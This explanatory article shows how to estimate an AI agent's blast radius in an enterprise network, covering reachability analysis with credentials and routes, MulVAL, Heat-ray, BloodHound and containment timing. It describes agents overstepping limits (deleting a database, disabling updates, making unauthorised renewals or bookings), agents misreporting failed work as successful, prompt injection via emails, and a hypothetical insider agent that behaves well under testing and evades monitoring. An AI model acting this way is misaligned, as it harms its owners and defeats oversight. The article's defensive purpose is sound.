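# Assessing the Blast Radius of an AI Agent in an Enterprise Network

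## What a blast-radius assessment estimates

A blast-radius assessment estimates how much harm an AI agent could do inside an organisation's network before somebody stops it. Companies make these estimates before they give an agent access to real systems, when they widen that access, and in the first hours after an agent misbehaves.

Suppose a wholesaler's finance department runs an agent that reads emailed supplier invoices in a shared mailbox each night, compares them with purchase orders, and submits payments. A blast-radius assessment estimates what the agent could reach if it went wrong. The mailbox, order records and payment system are easy to identify because someone deliberately gave the agent access to them. Indirect access is harder to identify, since the agent's server can connect to other servers, and the mailbox holds years of old messages, one of which may contain a password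 sent by a colleague. The estimate also depends on how long the agent runs, because it may find more access as the night goes on.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. The model on its own only produces text. The scaffolding, which engineers usually call the harness, sends the model its instructions, reads the text it produces, and runs whatever tool that text specifies, such as one that searches a mailbox or submits a payment. It then returns the result to the model, which produces its next request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a harness does not by itself restrict what the agent can do. If the harness lets the model run commands on the finance server, those commands can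 do whatever the server's account can do.

To get into another system the agent normally needs a credential, meaning anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or certificate. It also needs a network route, a connection that the network permits from one system to another. A payroll password is no use on a server from which the network blocks all traffic to payroll, and a route without a credential usually ends at a login prompt. (The account under which an action runs may also belong to someone other than the person who asked for it, which complicates the accounting.)

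When an intruder gets into one system and moves from there to others, security teams call it lateral movement. Credentials make this easy because systems often store credentials for other systems. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an attack that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. An attacker's AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found a leaked application secret, and used it to sign in to Microsoft's cloud identity service as a piece of software. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was pulling data from Azure Key Vault, where companies keep passwords and keys. Some of its requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but it corrected them about 28 seconds later without human help. This agent belonged to an intruder, but once it had signed in, an assessor would work out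 its reach in the same way as for the wholesaler's own agent, by starting with the account, listing what the account opens, and looking for further credentials inside.

### Definitions that stop in different places

People use "blast radius" for several different quantities. OpenAI separates three in its August guide for heads of security. The reachable surface consists of the systems and data the agent can get into, what it can do there, and where it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with security controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

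OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to the outside world. If a person must approve each message and email is the only way to send data out, the most the agent can complete alone is to read records it had no reason to read and write a draft. Approval does not undo the read or block other ways of sending data out. If the agent can also fetch web pages, it could disclose a customer's details to a page's owner by putting them into the address it requests. The maximum completed effect is then a disclosure rather than a read, even though the approval step has not changed. On a natural reading of the guide, the effective blast radius is wider still, because it includes harm that passes through a control when people operate it badly, such as when a tired reviewer approves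 a reply containing another customer's records.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defines blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before the agent needs a new authorisation decision. OpenAI's maximum completed effect has the same stopping point, but it picks out the worst outcome, while Jarmak counts everything up to that point. The blast radius depends on the agent's effective capabilities: credentials, file permissions, network routes, tool endpoints, delegated tokens, and services that will act on the agent's behalf. A warning in the prompt removes none of these. In Jarmak's main case, a practitioner reports that an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, and that nobody could recover the backups because the same credentials opened both the live database and the backup store. This is a single self-report, but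 a company can test directly for the defect it describes.

The definition is vague about what counts as a new decision. The database presumably checked the agent's credential when the delete request arrived and accepted it, which is a decision of a sort. The definition is therefore useful only if a new decision means one that the agent's existing credentials do not already determine. The definition also has to cover indirect routes. An agent that cannot delete a backup directly may still be able to assume an administrator's role, edit an access policy or retrieve a stored administrator's token, and Jarmak counts all of these.

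Other definitions are further off. In *Bounded Agents* (2026) the blast radius shrinks with use. Each resource *r* carries a weight, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1, and each agent has a ceiling, β_max, of which it has so far consumed β_consumed. The blast radius is then every resource in the agent's scope for which

blast(*r*) ≤ β_max − β_consumed.

An agent that hands work to a sub-agent cannot pass on a wider scope or a higher ceiling than its own, so an attacker who compromises the sub-agent gets at most what the parent had. This holds only if the sub-agent has no other source of authority, such as a password left in a mailbox. *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (2025), which covers Microsoft's cloud, instead measures spread, defining an account's blast radius as the greatest organisational distance between any two of its permissions. A high score means the account reaches into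 unrelated parts of the company. These measures are not interchangeable, so a security product's "blast radius score" means little until the buyer knows which quantity it computes.

For the invoice agent, the useful definition of blast radius is the harm the agent could do before someone stops it, using the systems, data and credentials it can reach. This definition combines OpenAI's emphasis on harm with Jarmak's emphasis on reach, and adds a time limit. Reachability analysis applies known routes and credentials repeatedly until it finds nothing new. The result, called the reachable set, is everything the agent could get to with unlimited time, but the invoice agent has only until someone intervenes.

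### Malfunction, manipulation and working against the owner

An agent can malfunction, be manipulated through text it reads, or deliberately work against its owner. NIST uses different categories: attacks through adversarial data, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour is still a threat. The last category includes both unintentional error and the pursuit of misaligned objectives. An assessor needs to distinguish the two because they lead to different guesses about what the agent will do next and how visible it will be.

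An agent can malfunction by mishandling a routine error or by meeting its goal in a way nobody wanted. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the agent submits a change and gets back a server error that does not reveal whether the change went through. An agent that resubmits without checking may make the change twice, which for the wholesaler would mean a double payment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. In August, ABC News reported a real case in which an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. The assistant had also removed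 another customer from a waiting list and, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted, could not reverse the removal.

When an agent malfunctions with no attacker choosing targets, most of the harm should fall close to its ordinary work, and the assessor can roughly estimate the likelihood from how often the agent makes mistakes in routine use. Long chains of lateral movement seem unlikely, but an agent could produce one if it treats access controls as obstacles to its task. A malfunction can be hard to spot even though the agent has no reason to hide it. Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent that has deleted data or bypassed a control will sometimes report that the task went fine.

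Manipulation usually works by prompt injection. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where an adversary types hostile instructions into the agent's own input channel, from indirect injection, where the instructions are in web pages, documents, emails, files or tool responses that the agent retrieves. Anyone who knows the address of the invoice mailbox can attempt an indirect injection. The likelihood of manipulation depends on who can put text in front of the agent and how often the agent follows instructions injected this way. The order of steps changes too, since an outsider who wants money will try to go straight to the payment system and leave the rest of the network alone. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar scenario, in which an attacker compromises a low-risk tool used by a procurement agent with broad access to finance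 systems, email and contracts. The attacker inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments without setting off an alert. Detection is delayed because the logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent.

Assessors know least about agents that work against their owners with no outsider involved. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that training has left with a goal its owner did not intend, and that behaves correctly whenever someone is testing or monitoring it. The survey's claim that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent is true by definition, because an agent that was detected would not fit the description. The claim does not establish how many such agents exist, or whether a real agent could tell tests from deployment reliably enough to be one, so an assessor has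 no base rate to use. If the agent were like this, it might weaken the logs first, copy credentials well before using them, and move slowly enough to avoid triggering alarms.

The reach may be the same for all three causes. The underlying problem, according to *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), is that a company fixes an agent's permissions in advance, while the agent's trustworthiness varies with what it has just read. An agent allowed to read email so that it can summarise meeting notes can use the same permission to extract password-reset links. The paper also argues that no general method can verify in advance that an arbitrary agent will never take a forbidden action. The proof constructs an agent that runs a given program and deletes everything if, and only if, the program finishes. A perfect verifier for that agent could also determine whether any program finishes, which is known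 to be impossible.

The proof rules out a perfect yes-or-no answer for every conceivable agent but still allows a probability or an upper limit for one agent in one network. Shi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from it that nobody can quantify the risk beforehand. If the invoice agent holds no credential that the backup server accepts, and has no way to obtain one, it cannot log in there and delete the backups (though a software flaw might let it in without logging in). An assessor can establish this without predicting the agent's intentions, which is the main reason to calculate reach separately from behaviour.

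### The clock

Suppose the wholesaler's agent does go wrong. All the times below are invented.

| Moment | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| First unauthorised action | 01:10: the agent uses a password from an old email to log in to a file server |
| First alert | 01:25: monitoring software flags the unusual login |
| Recognition | 07:40: an analyst reads the alert and sees that it is a real problem |
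| Containment | 08:30: the agent can do no more |
| Public disclosure | Three weeks later: the company tells its suppliers and the press |

Time to detection runs from the agent's first unauthorised action until someone recognises it, which took six and a half hours in this case. Time to containment runs from the same starting point until the agent can do nothing more, which took seven hours and twenty minutes. A company that counted the first alert as detection would report fifteen minutes, but that only measures how quickly its software raised an alert. Monitoring produces far more alerts than people can read. Inside Privacy's *NIST publishes updated incident response recommendations and considerations* lists measures that NIST marks as high priority, including technology that filters large sets of potentially adverse events down to a subset. The agent can continue until the filtering works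 and someone acts on the remaining alerts.

It can be hard to determine when to start timing an incident, because an agent's first unauthorised action can pass every technical check and so may not trigger an alert. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, but the renewal is still unauthorised because nobody gave the agent the task of signing contracts.

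Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials are separate parts of containment, as OpenAI points out: a token that the agent has already passed to another service may keep working after the agent stops, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. At the wholesaler, the analyst kills the agent's process at 07:50, but the file-server password stays valid until 08:30. If the agent had sent that password to an outsider, the outsider could have used it for another forty minutes. Containment also does not undo what the agent has already done, so it cannot bring back data that has left the company.

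Public disclosure matters here mainly because its date is often the only one outsiders learn, but disclosure does not stop anyone. A time calculated from that date measures how long the company took to go public.

An assessment therefore has to estimate what the agent has reached by time *t* and how likely it is still to be running then. Let *S*(*t*) be the probability that containment takes longer than *t*. If an agent has gone wrong and is heading for a system it needs time *x* to reach, the probability that it gets there before anyone stops it is *S*(*x*). For example, the wholesaler's agent might need 20 minutes to reach the payroll files and six hours to reach the backups. If *S* is 0.9 at 20 minutes and 0.6 at six hours, the payroll files have a 90% chance of exposure and the backups 60%. If the company could always contain the agent within an hour, the backups would be safe, but the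 payroll files might still have a 90% chance of exposure.

The two halves are not independent. Fast movement tends to be easier to detect, so containment comes sooner. An agent that is hiding may take three days to reach payroll instead of 20 minutes, and still be running when it gets there. A single pair of curves for "the agent going wrong" would average these cases and describe none of them, so each of the three causes needs its own pair.

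Most kinds of evidence cover either reach or timing, but not both. Graph calculations and configuration records help estimate what a particular agent could reach, and studies of real organisations show how far such reach tends to extend. Breach statistics give times to detection, mostly for human intruders. Controlled tests measure how fast agents move and how often monitors catch them. Reconstructed incidents occasionally show reach and timing together.

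## Calculating reach from network routes and credentials

Reachability analysis combines facts about a network with rules for what an agent can do given those facts. For example, the agent's host may have a route to the file server, and the file server may store a key for the backup server. (A host is any computer on the network.) One rule is enough for logins. If the agent controls a system with a route to system *y* and holds a credential that *y* accepts, it can get into *y*. It then has every credential stored on *y* and can use every route out of *y*.

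The calculation has four steps:

1. List the host the agent runs on and the credentials it holds at the start.
2. Find every system for which the rule's conditions all hold.
3. Add those systems to the list, along with the credentials and routes they provide.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass adds nothing new.

The finished list is the reachable set. The calculation always stops because the network has a limited number of systems and credentials, and nothing comes off the list. The order of additions does not affect the result, since a system that qualifies on one pass still qualifies on the next, so an assessor does not have to guess which system the agent would try first.

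A login needs both a route and a credential. An agent can copy a password from one system and use it from another, so the rule allows the route and the credential to come from different systems the agent controls.

### Six systems at the wholesaler

Suppose the wholesaler has six systems besides the agent's own host, arranged as follows. (The earlier timing examples assumed a way into the payroll files, which this layout closes.)

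| System | Has a route from | Accepts | Where the agent could find that credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice application | Agent's host | Invoice token | The agent already holds it |
| File server | Agent's host | File-server account | Invoice application |
| HR system | Agent's host | HR password | Nowhere in the data |
| Backup server | File server | Shared key | File server |
| Payroll | Nothing | Shared key | File server |
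| Customer database | Backup server | Database password | Backup server |

On the first pass, the agent gets into the invoice application. It can also connect to the file server and the HR system, but it has no credential for either. The invoice application stores the file-server account, so the second pass adds the file server. The agent enters it from its own host because the invoice application has no routes. The file server provides the shared key and a route to the backup server, so the third pass adds the backup server. The same key would open payroll, but no system has a route there. The backup server provides the database password and a route to the customer database, which the fourth pass adds. The fifth pass adds nothing, so the agent can reach four of the six systems.

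This calculation assumes that an agent that gets into a system can read everything on it. A token that can only submit invoices might not let the agent see the settings where the application keeps the file-server account, and the agent would then never get past the first system. A more careful model lists "file server as an ordinary user" and "file server as an administrator" separately and records which credentials each level of access lets the agent read.

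Simpler calculations give different answers for the same network:

| What the assessor counts | Systems | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct permission | Invoice application | 1 of 6 |
| Routes alone | Invoice application, file server, HR system, backup server, customer database | 5 of 6 |
| Credentials alone | Invoice application, file server, backup server, payroll, customer database | 5 of 6 |
| Routes and credentials together | Invoice application, file server, backup server, customer database | 4 of 6 |

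An assessor who checks only direct permissions misses three systems, including the customer database. Checking only network routes or only credentials gives the same total, but checking only routes wrongly includes the HR system, and checking only credentials wrongly includes payroll.

Every system in the joint answer also appears in both the routes-only and credentials-only answers. The joint calculation adds a system only when the agent has both a route and a credential for it. Each of the other calculations checks only one of those requirements, so it must also add that system at some point. At the wholesaler, the joint answer happens to include every system that the other two share.

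In other networks the joint answer is smaller than the overlap. Suppose the backup server took connections from the HR system instead of the file server. Routes alone would still give five systems, because that calculation doesn't require a password to pass through the HR system. Credentials alone would also still give five, because the shared key is still on the file server. The overlap would still be four systems. But the agent could no longer enter the backup server, since the only route starts inside the HR system, and without the backup server it would never find the database password, so it would reach only two systems. A company that uses one product to analyse firewall rules and another to analyse accounts therefore gets only an upper limit on the agent's reach if it keeps the systems that appear in both reports.

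### Why an ordinary path search gets this wrong

An attack path is a sequence of steps from a starting point to a target, each made possible by the earlier ones. A network can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each system and arrows joining the points. Programs that search for paths through a graph are fast and widely available, but each arrow can represent only one condition, that anyone at the first system can reach the second.

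The agent can reach four of the wholesaler's six systems, but two obvious ways to draw the network give the wrong count. If every route and every stored credential is an arrow, the search reaches all six, because a route alone is enough to reach the HR system and the shared key alone is enough to reach payroll. If the assessor draws an arrow only where one system has both the route and the credential, the search stops after one system. No arrow leads to the file server, because its account is in the invoice application while the route starts at the agent's host.

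A path search can handle joint conditions if each point represents a combination of systems that the agent might control. Six systems have 64 such combinations, which is manageable, but a hundred systems have more than 10³⁰. Some early attack-graph tools worked roughly this way, using a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can enter. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik) describes a test on five hosts with eight exploits (techniques for abusing a flaw or a weak setting). The test took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows.

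Their alternative, published in 2002, uses one point for each fact. The same test involved 229 yes-or-no facts, so it needs at most 229 points. The calculation marks the facts that are true at the start, then those that one step can make true, then those that need a further step, and so on until it finds no new facts. It generalizes the four-step calculation above by allowing a step to have any number of conditions. One of their steps uses an old program for copying files between machines. The intruder can take this step only if a machine has that program, the intruder can run commands on that machine, the victim trusts that machine, and the two are connected over the network.

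### MulVAL

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) turned the idea into a working security tool called MulVAL. It stores everything in a language called Datalog, as facts and if-then rules that take effect only when all their conditions hold. A scanner on each host reports the host's settings and known flaws, and a firewall-management tool can supply the routes.

MulVAL's rule for shared files has the same structure as the wholesaler's login rule. An intruder can read a folder on a file server if they have full control of another machine, the file server is configured to share the folder with that machine, and the two can communicate over the network. Other rules cover entry without a credential. If a program has a flaw that lets outsiders run their own code, an intruder who can send traffic to it gains the program's privileges. Under a separate rule for movement, an intruder who controls one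 machine can send traffic wherever that machine can.

In the paper's main example, an outsider wants a project plan stored on an office workstation. The firewall allows connections from the internet only to the web server, which the outsider takes over through a flaw. The web server can connect to the file server, where the outsider uses another flaw to replace one of the programs that the workstations load, then waits for an employee to run it. Scanning each machine separately would not reveal this path, because the workstation's only weakness is that it runs programs from the file server.

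The same reasoning can show that a flaw is less urgent than it looks. Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on a small real network whose workstations had four known flaws. The analysis showed that only one gave outsiders a way in, so the administrators could patch that one and put off the other three patches, which required reboots.

The original MulVAL could list attack paths one at a time, but this worked poorly in practice. An intruder who must get through 20 stages, with two options at each, has only 40 options in total but more than a million possible paths. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) reports this kind of growth in the number of paths on a real network of only 20 machines. Its solution, the logical attack graph, records options instead of paths. The graph has nodes for facts and nodes for rule applications. A rule application needs all of the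 facts that feed into it, while a fact needs only one rule application that produces it.

For the wholesaler, one fact would be "the agent controls the file server". The rule application that produces it would need three other facts: the agent controls its own host, that host has a route to the file server, and the agent holds the file-server account. If an emailed password also opened the file server, the graph would gain a second rule application producing the same fact, and everything derived from that fact would stay the same. Someone can find out why the customer database is reachable by tracing the graph backwards from it.

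### How long the calculation takes

The simple version of the calculation checks every rule on every pass. A faster version gives each rule a counter of its conditions not yet met. When a fact becomes true, the program visits only the rules that use that fact and lowers their counters by one. A rule takes effect when its counter reaches zero. Since a fact becomes true at most once, the program handles each condition of each rule at most once, so it runs in linear time, meaning the total time is proportional to the size of the rule set.

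Twenty rules describe the wholesaler's network. Five cover which systems the agent can connect to and from where, three cover what it finds on each system, and six cover which credential opens which system. The other six cover logins, each of which requires a connection and a working credential. The 20 rules have 26 conditions in total. A complete run marks 23 of them as met and then stops. The remaining three are that the agent holds the HR password, that it can log in to the HR system with it, and that it can connect to payroll.

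Writing separate rules for connections and credentials also keeps the rule set small. If a server accepts connections from 50 systems and takes any of 20 credentials, a single combined login rule has to cover 1,000 pairings. With separate rules, the assessor needs 50 for connections, 20 for credentials, and one to join them.

Even when computing time is linear in the size of the rule set, it can grow faster than the number of hosts. According to Ammann and colleagues, the number of concrete rules produced by a general rule about two hosts can grow with the square of the number of hosts, and by a rule about three hosts with the cube. (Their own method has a looser upper bound on running time than the counter method, because it goes back over the exploits at each layer.) MulVAL's timings show about this kind of growth. On synthetic networks, its reasoning took 3.85 seconds for 1,000 hosts and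 15.8 seconds for 2,000 on a desktop computer of the time. Building the full logical attack graph is slower. In tests with up to 1,000 machines, the time grew at a rate between the square and the cube of the number of machines. *Practical Attack Graph Generation for Network Defense* (2006) reports a different graph that grows almost linearly on typical networks. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for most companies, and collecting accurate facts probably takes far more work.

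### Identity snowballs

MulVAL's main examples rely on software flaws. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) examines how far an intruder can get with ordinary logins, in what it calls an identity snowball attack. Its example uses Kerberos, a widely used system that lets people sign in once and then use many machines. When an employee signs in, her computer receives a ticket that lets it make requests in her name, and stores the ticket so she doesn't have to retype her password. An intruder who takes over the computer also gets the ticket.

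The intruder can then change anything on every machine where Alice has administrator rights. Other people have signed in to some of those machines and left tickets that the intruder can use to reach more machines. The intruder can also wait for someone with useful access to sign in. Kerberos is working as intended, since its purpose is to let a computer act for the person using it.

Heat-ray, the software that Dunagan and colleagues built, represents this as a credential graph, a map of which identities can log in to which systems and which credentials are exposed there. It has exactly four kinds of arrow:

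- from a machine to an account that has signed in on it,
- from an account to a group it belongs to,
- from an account to a machine it administers,
- from a group to a machine its members administer.

Each arrow expresses one condition, so an ordinary path search works, and the software can cope with hundreds of thousands of machines.

Heat-ray keeps its model simple by leaving out network routes. In the wholesaler example, it would count payroll as reachable because it considers only credentials. Dunagan and colleagues acknowledge that firewalls and segmentation (dividing a network into zones with limited traffic between them) can stop some of these steps, but they argue that intruders have so many techniques that relying on these barriers is usually unsafe. That seems reasonable for office computers on an open internal network, but less convincing for an AI agent that a company has put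 on an isolated server, where the lack of network routes may be the main protection.

The snowball idea mostly affects what an assessor counts as a credential on a host, which has to include more than the passwords saved on disk. If an administrator signs in to the agent's server on Friday to install updates, an agent that has taken control of the server may be able to use the administrator's ticket, even though no ticket was there when the assessor checked on Thursday.

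### Weights and probabilities

Assessors often want to know which path is easiest or most likely, so they give each step a weight instead of treating it as something that either works or fails. Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, describe an early tool that finds the attack paths with a high probability of success or low effort. To score a single path, assessors add the effort of its steps and multiply their probabilities. If four steps are independent and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole path succeeds about 66% of the time.

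Both sums are harder to calculate when a step requires several conditions at once. Suppose a login needs a route and a credential, and the agent gets both by breaking into the same server. Adding up the effort for each condition counts the break-in twice. If it is counted only once, finding the attack with the fewest steps is an NP-complete problem, as Ammann and colleagues note from earlier research. No known method keeps the worst-case running time manageable as such a problem grows. Ammann and colleagues instead look for an attack from which no step can be dropped. It is quick to find, but a completely different attack might be shorter.

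Treating conditions as independent when they depend on the same account can make the estimated probability of reaching a target too low or too high. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of stealing an administrator's account that provides both the route and the credential for a target. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 25%, but the true figure is 50%. If the account instead opens two separate ways into the target, each sufficient on its own, treating them as independent gives 75%, but the true figure is still 50%.

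Formulas that spread risk across a whole network at once can have similar problems. Chen, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement*, calculate reach by multiplying a matrix repeatedly until the result settles. Let **r**ₜ be a list with a 1 for each host the intruder controls after *t* rounds, and let the matrix **B** record, for each pair of hosts, how many users can access both. Then

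**r**ₜ₊₁ = T(**r**ₜ + **B** **r**ₜ),

where T cuts any value above 1 back to 1. An intruder moves from one host to another whenever some user has access to both, so this again is reach by credentials alone.

For movement through applications, Chen and colleagues use the probability of breaking into each host through each application. They add up the contributions from hosts the intruder already controls and treat the new host as lost if the total exceeds its "hardening level", a number between 0 and 1. The total is useful for ranking hosts, but it overstates the chance that a host falls. For example, two independent 50% chances add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. The combined version of the formula also adds the login term to the application term, so either can be enough on its own. That makes sense if the application has a flaw that needs no password, but it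 would be wrong for an ordinary login, where the agent needs both a connection and a credential.

Simulation avoids most of this. In each trial, a program randomly decides which steps work, using the assessor's probabilities, and then runs the four-step calculation on those steps. After several thousand trials, the share in which the agent reached the customer database estimates the probability that it would. When several steps depend on the same event, such as the theft of one account, the program decides the outcome of that event once per trial. Each trial takes little computing time. The estimates are only as good as the assessor's probabilities, so an assessor who would have to make those up should probably report the plain reachable set instead.

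### Choke points and the cheapest fix

A choke point is a system, route or credential that every attack path to a target depends on. An analyst can easily find the choke points for one target by deleting each item in turn and rerunning the calculation. At the wholesaler, the file-server account inside the invoice application is a choke point for the file server, the backup server and the customer database. The route from the agent's host to the file server is another, because a joint step fails if either of its conditions fails.

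Some targets have no single choke point. If two accounts can open the same database, deleting either one doesn't change the reachable set, and a company that tests one deletion at a time will conclude that neither account matters. Heat-ray scores each arrow by how many shortest paths cross it, so both accounts would get some weight. The administrator also accepts or rejects each proposed change, and the software learns from the answers to avoid repeatedly proposing the removal of permissions people need for their jobs.

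How hard it is to find the cheapest set of removals depends on the graph. If every arrow expresses a single condition, and the company wants to cut one starting point off from one target, standard methods find the cheapest cut quickly. Joint conditions can make the problem much harder. If a vault opens with any of three pairs of keys (A and B, B and C, or C and D), the company must remove at least one key from every pair, and removing B and C is enough. With thousands of overlapping pairs, this is the vertex cover problem, for which no known method is both exact and reliably fast. Any vertex cover problem can be written as such a vault, so a fast method for removals with joint conditions would also solve vertex cover quickly.

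Heat-ray looks for a few arrows whose removal would split the whole network into large separate pieces, rather than protecting one chosen target. This makes the exact problem computationally hard even without joint conditions, so Heat-ray solves an approximate version and ranks the results. Chen and colleagues pick removals one after another because comparing every combination would take too long. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, studied removals and decoys in Active Directory, the Microsoft product that most large companies use to manage accounts and permissions. All the underlying problems in the thesis are intractable. Ngo criticises earlier work for assuming that the graph does not change and for proposing removals that a working company could not accept.

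An approximate answer is still useful. Finding the best set of removals is hard, and a company may never know whether it has done so, but it can easily check whether a proposed set works on the data it has by running the reachability calculation once more.

### Missing facts and temporary access

The result depends on the facts supplied. Because the rules only add things, a missing fact can make the reachable set too small but never too large. The HR password is absent from the wholesaler's data, but it may still exist somewhere at the wholesaler. If an HR manager once saved it in a spreadsheet on the file server, the agent would find it after getting into that server. Its true reach would then be five systems, but the calculation would still give four, with no sign that anything was missing.

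Dunagan and colleagues list several ways errors entered their data, or could have. Their periodic scans of administrator rights could miss recent changes, and group membership could change after the database recorded it. A machine under an intruder's control could also report false settings. They limited this last problem by taking login records from the central sign-in server, where the machine could not alter them. Likewise, if an agent could tamper with the records on its own host, the assessor should get the facts from another source where possible.

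The calculation also assumes that the agent never loses anything it has gained. Ammann and colleagues call this assumption monotonicity and defend it as roughly true of most attacks. In one of their examples, an intruder relays traffic through a machine in the middle and uses up its only free port. The intruder can't relay other traffic while the port is in use, but can switch it back and forth between two attacks. Ammann and colleagues also state that they do not model an intruder who gets caught.

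The assumption is weaker for an AI agent than it was for the intruders of 2002, because many modern credentials expire. Suppose an agent picks up a token that lasts 15 minutes, and the route it needs opens only during a nightly maintenance window. The calculation combines the token and the route even if the token always expires before the window opens. Heat-ray deliberately makes a similar simplification by ignoring the time of each login, on the worst-case assumption that people will sign in to the same machines again. Ngo's thesis instead assigns a time to each connection and counts a path only if its connections appear in the right order.

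Missing facts make the reachable set too small, while treating gains as permanent makes it too large, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. The reachable set is a true upper limit only if the data are complete and no control fails in a way the data do not show.

### Assuming that a control fails

An assessor can account for undiscovered flaws by assuming one exists and working out what would follow. MulVAL can do this by adding a hypothetical flaw to one program at a time and rerunning the calculation, which shows whether the network could withstand a newly announced flaw. It can also test every pair of programs. On a synthetic network of 1,000 hosts running 20 kinds of program, testing the programs one at a time took 12 seconds and testing all 190 pairs took 273 seconds.

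An assessor can apply the same method to the wholesaler by assuming that the HR system's login check fails, so that anyone who can connect can get in. The agent's host already has a route to the HR system, so the first pass now adds it, and the agent reaches five systems. The same assumption about payroll changes nothing, because the agent already has a key for payroll and lacks only a route. To add payroll, the assessor has to assume that the network blocking fails. If both the HR login check and the network blocking fail, the agent reaches all six systems.

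It makes sense to report these results separately from the main count. Known facts show that the agent can reach four systems, while reaching the HR system or payroll would require one failure. The number of failures doesn't measure how likely the agent is to get in, since the HR system might run on badly outdated software while payroll sits behind a firewall that the company tests every month. One failure may also affect many machines, which is why MulVAL applies a hypothetical flaw to every host that runs the program. If the HR system shares its login software with 30 other systems, the assessor should assume that the login check fails on all of them.

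If every login check fails, the agent can reach every system it has a route to, which at the wholesaler means everything except payroll. If all network blocking fails, it can reach every system that accepts its credentials, which means everything except the HR system. Each of the two separate counts of five is therefore the worst case for the failure of one kind of control, though neither is a correct estimate of the agent's present reach.

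## Tracing an agent's identities through configuration records

A company already has most of the facts needed to calculate reachability, but different teams keep them in different systems. Joining the records about an AI agent is harder than joining those about an employee, because the agent's acting identity (the account under which an action runs) can change several times between someone's request and the system that carries it out.

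Seven kinds of record supply most of the graph:

| Record | Step it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity directory | From an account to its groups and administrative roles | Permissions that take effect only at sign-in |
| Cloud roles | From an account to the cloud resources it can read or change | Credentials inside those resources |
| OAuth grants (permissions an application holds on a user's behalf) | From an application to that user's data | How much the user can open, which sets the real limit |
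| Secret stores | From an account to the vaults it can open | Which system each secret opens |
| Firewall rules | Network routes between systems | Whether the agent can log in at the far end |
| Tool connections | From an agent to the account its tool signs in with | What the tool lets the agent do with that account |
| Workflow definitions | From a workflow to the accounts and other workflows it uses | What those accounts can reach elsewhere |

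Microsoft's identity directory, Entra ID, can give an agent its own identity. According to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), this identity can receive group memberships, directory roles, delegated OAuth grants and application permissions. Microsoft stops agents from becoming Global Administrators, but an agent can still be a Windows 365 Administrator. That role can manage security groups, so the agent may be able to add an account to a group with access to something valuable. Compass Security also noticed during testing that Microsoft's list of roles open to agents omits Security Reader, so an assessor should read the actual assignments and not rely on the documentation.

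An agent identity can also inherit permissions from the template that Microsoft calls its blueprint. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports that inherited delegated permissions take effect when Entra issues a token and don't appear on the agent identity itself. Semperis, an identity-security firm, describes recent additions to the beta version of Microsoft's directory interface that list inherited roles and grants. A collection program that neither reads those additions nor works out the permissions from the blueprint will undercount the agent's access without warning.

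Cloud roles need care because it is hard to tell a role's reach from its name. Robbins (2025) explains in *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* that a role assignment has three parts: the account, the role and the scope, which is the set of objects the role covers. Depending on the scope, the same role might cover one test database or everything the company runs.

Vault records show which accounts can open a vault, but not what the passwords inside it give access to. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists a script that graphs permissions on vaults in the password manager 1Password, but someone still has to find out what each password opens. A collector could read the secrets and try them, but it would then hold every credential in the company and be a more attractive target for an intruder than any agent.

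Workflow definitions are easy to overlook because many look like ordinary program files. SpecterOps, the security company behind the attack-path tool BloodHound, documents several attack-path steps that start in GitHub, where many companies keep their code and the automated jobs that test and publish it. For example, a repository can assume a cloud identity, so someone who can change the repository's jobs may be able to use that identity without seeing a password.

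### How BloodHound turns records into steps

BloodHound represents accounts, groups and machines as points in a graph and searches for paths between them. An ordinary path search cannot handle conditions that must hold together, so BloodHound has to deal with them before the search starts.

Robbins, one of BloodHound's creators, gives the example of Bob, an administrator who can add a new secret to an application's account and then sign in as that application. Bob can do this only if his role includes that power and its scope covers the application. BloodHound stores each of these facts as a "non-traversable" arrow, which stays on the map but is ignored by the path search. Where the whole pattern is present, a rule adds a "traversable" arrow straight from Bob to the application. If Bob's role only lets him read the directory, the rule adds nothing.

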